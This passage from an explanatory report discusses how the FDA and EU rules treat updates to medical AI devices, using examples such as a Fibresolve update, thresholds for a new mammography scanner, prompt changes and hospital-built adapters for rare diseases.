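The FDA illustrates this with invented products. One analyses photographs of skin lesions, and its plan allows new cameras that meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two smartphones that meet the specification and pass the planned tests. It can't add a heat-sensing camera or offer the product directly to patients without a new submission, because the plan covers neither.

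Site-specific adapters could fit into such a plan. The guidance allows "local adaptations" if the plan explains which local conditions justify them. In another of its examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. But the manufacturer needs a new submission if it has to use a different reference standard (the method of deciding the correct answer) from the one in the protocol. This could easily happen with a rare disease, for example if the protocol requires a panel of three specialists and the next hospital has only one.

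The guidance also says that test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. This makes sense for a single model used at many hospitals, but an adapter for one hospital has to work on that hospital's patients. A manufacturer that wants local adapters would have to justify a different test, and each site would probably need its own test cases.

### An update under a plan

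*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, a product that analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease usually classed as rare. The manufacturer, IMVARIA, added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The original network still handles patients without a lung capacity measurement.

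Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 37 of them and the old one 34, and the new version also raised slightly fewer false alarms. These differences may be due to chance, but the plan didn't require an improvement. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and the company had to show that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse than the old one on both measures. Since the old version detected 41% of the patients with the disease, a ten-point drop would have meant detecting about a quarter fewer of them.

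The company had used the same 300 patients to support the original authorisation. Reusing them reduces the need for new labels, which matters for a rare disease, and allows a direct comparison between versions. But the patients entered the source studies between 2005 and 2018, so testing on them can't reveal a problem with a scanner introduced since then. If the company tests many updates on them, it may also choose a version that suits these patients by chance. The research team includes company staff.

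Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). For 28% of the plans, the public documents left out at least one element the researchers looked for, such as how the manufacturer will tell users about a change.

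*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. The researchers probably counted differently, because if both counts were right, only 15 of the other 626 devices, or about 2%, would have a plan. On either count, at least five out of six devices had no plan. Their manufacturers can still update them, but each significant change needs its own submission.

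### Planned changes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act similarly allows for planned changes. It classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to check it. A significant change to a high-risk system can require a new assessment, unless the manufacturer specified the change in advance and documented it for the first assessment. This exception includes changes to a system that keeps learning after its release.

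These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own EU safety rules. A medical device on the market before the 2028 date comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. A major update could therefore bring an old model under the Act, which gives its manufacturer a reason to avoid one.

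The existing device rules apply in the meantime and will still apply afterwards. They require the notified body to approve changes to a device it has certified if those changes could affect safety or performance. A plan that satisfies the AI Act may therefore not be enough. Under the same device rules, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This could include a hospital that fits its own adapter to a commercial product.

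### A hospital adds a scanner

Suppose a hospital uses an authorised commercial model to flag suspicious mammograms, and it buys a second mammography machine from a different manufacturer. In the first month, the model flags 6% of the women scanned on the old machine and 12% of those scanned on the new one. The human readers recall about the same share of women from both machines, so differences between the women probably don't explain the gap. The hospital and the model's manufacturer consider three changes.

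| | New threshold | Refitted LoRA adapter | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to make the change | None if they match the old flag rate; confirmed cancers if they aim for a set sensitivity | Confirmed diagnoses for images from the new machine, some of them for choosing settings | The same, and usually the original training data too |
| Labels to test it | Separate women with and without cancer, imaged on the new machine | The same | The same |
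| Further tests | Whether the threshold still holds after each software update | A new threshold, and the old machine if both share the adapter | A new threshold, the old machine and every group of patients the model serves |
| US approval | None if the product's instructions allow local thresholds; otherwise a plan that covers it, or possibly a new submission | A plan that covers local retraining, or probably a new submission | A plan that covers retraining, or probably a new submission |
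| EU approval | The notified body's, if the change could affect safety or performance | Probably the notified body's | Probably the notified body's |

The test labels take the longest to collect, and the hospital needs them whichever change it makes. Suppose it wants 50 women with cancer for the test, which would still leave a wide margin of error. At the London deployment's rate of about eight cancers found per 1,000 women screened, the hospital would have to screen about 6,300 women on the new machine. At 30 women each working day, that would take around ten months. Training an adapter requires additional cancer cases, because the hospital can't reuse training cases in the test.

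The manufacturer could shorten the wait by collecting cases from other hospitals with the same machine. One test might then cover all these hospitals, as long as they use the same update rather than a separate adapter for each.

The FDA's test is whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the number of weights that change doesn't determine the regulatory requirements either. A threshold is a single number, but new thresholds in Aberdeen cut Mia's recall rate by nearly three-quarters. IMVARIA added a network to Fibresolve without a new submission because its plan allowed this. A 35-megabyte adapter that isn't in any plan could need more paperwork than that network did.

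Using an unchanged model on a new scanner may still involve a regulatory change. If the authorisation covers only certain scanners, the manufacturer has to add the new one. The FDA lists new makes and models of imaging equipment among the changes a plan can include, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the model works on the new machine.

Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, say that anyone who retrains a model, moves a threshold or alters how data enter the model should check again that it performs as claimed. They also recommend a fixed version number for each release and a record of the data and software behind it. Their article is about laboratory tests, but the hospital could use the same rule for its mammograms.

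In this example, the hospital should probably try adjusting the threshold first, which is enough if the model still ranks the women well on the new machine. But the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to check the ranking, so even the simplest repair requires labels.

### Changes to prompts and documents

A new prompt or a new set of documents can change a diagnosis without changing any of the model's weights. In *SMMILE*, irrelevant examples in the prompt made answers worse. If the software is a medical device, the manufacturer therefore has to ask the same question about a new prompt as about a new adapter.

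Some of these changes are easy to plan. When a guideline changes, the manufacturer can replace the document, rerun a fixed set of cases and compare the answers. The set should include cases the new guideline affects and cases it shouldn't affect. This is much less work than retraining if someone has already written and labelled the cases.

Software that changes without anyone deciding to update it is harder to test. DeepRare searches the web, so its answers can change when a website does. Evo-MedAgent stores a new entry after each case, which resembles what the FDA calls automatic modification. The FDA is willing to consider plans for such systems and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the automatic updates can go. For a diagnostic agent, a plan might allow new entries only from confirmed cases and require a test after every hundred entries.

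A company that provides the underlying general model over the internet may also replace it with a newer version, and a prompt that worked well with the old version may work badly with the new one. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a change plan does not permit unrestricted model replacement. Hospitals could ask the provider to keep the old version available until they have tested the new one.

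Many prompt-based hospital tools write notes or suggest billing codes. They aren't medical devices, so none of these rules apply to them. Often the only check on them is the hospital's own testing, which the surveys suggest is uneven.

### Whether hospitals should adapt models themselves

Hospitals have good reasons to adapt models themselves. They see problems first and hold the images that would help to fix them, while the manufacturer may have no change plan and little interest in one site's scanner. For a rare disease, there may be no commercial product at all. EU device rules let a hospital make and use its own device without a notified body's certificate under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

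The main argument against hospitals training their own adapters is that they may be unable to tell when they have made a model worse. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, retraining on a single labelled image usually made the model worse. A hospital with few labels for training also has few for testing. Nearly three in ten hospitals that use machine learning don't test most of their models for accuracy, and they seem unlikely to test their own adapters more carefully.

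Local versions also leave fewer patients for testing each version. Suppose 50 hospitals each see four patients a year with a certain disease. A single shared model could be tested on 200 patients a year, but if each hospital had its own adapter, each version could be tested on only four. A fault that causes the model to miss one patient in ten would soon show up in the shared model. With separate adapters, most of the hospitals would see no missed patients in a year, and the rest could attribute theirs to chance.

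For rare diseases, it therefore makes more sense for a manufacturer or a network of specialist centres to train one adapter and test it on cases from all sites. Each hospital could then check it on local patients and adjust the threshold within agreed limits. The EU exemption also prohibits a hospital from transferring its device to a separate legal entity, which would restrict a network without a commercial partner. If an adapter counts as part of the device, a hospital could train one for its own patients but would need certification to give it to another hospital.
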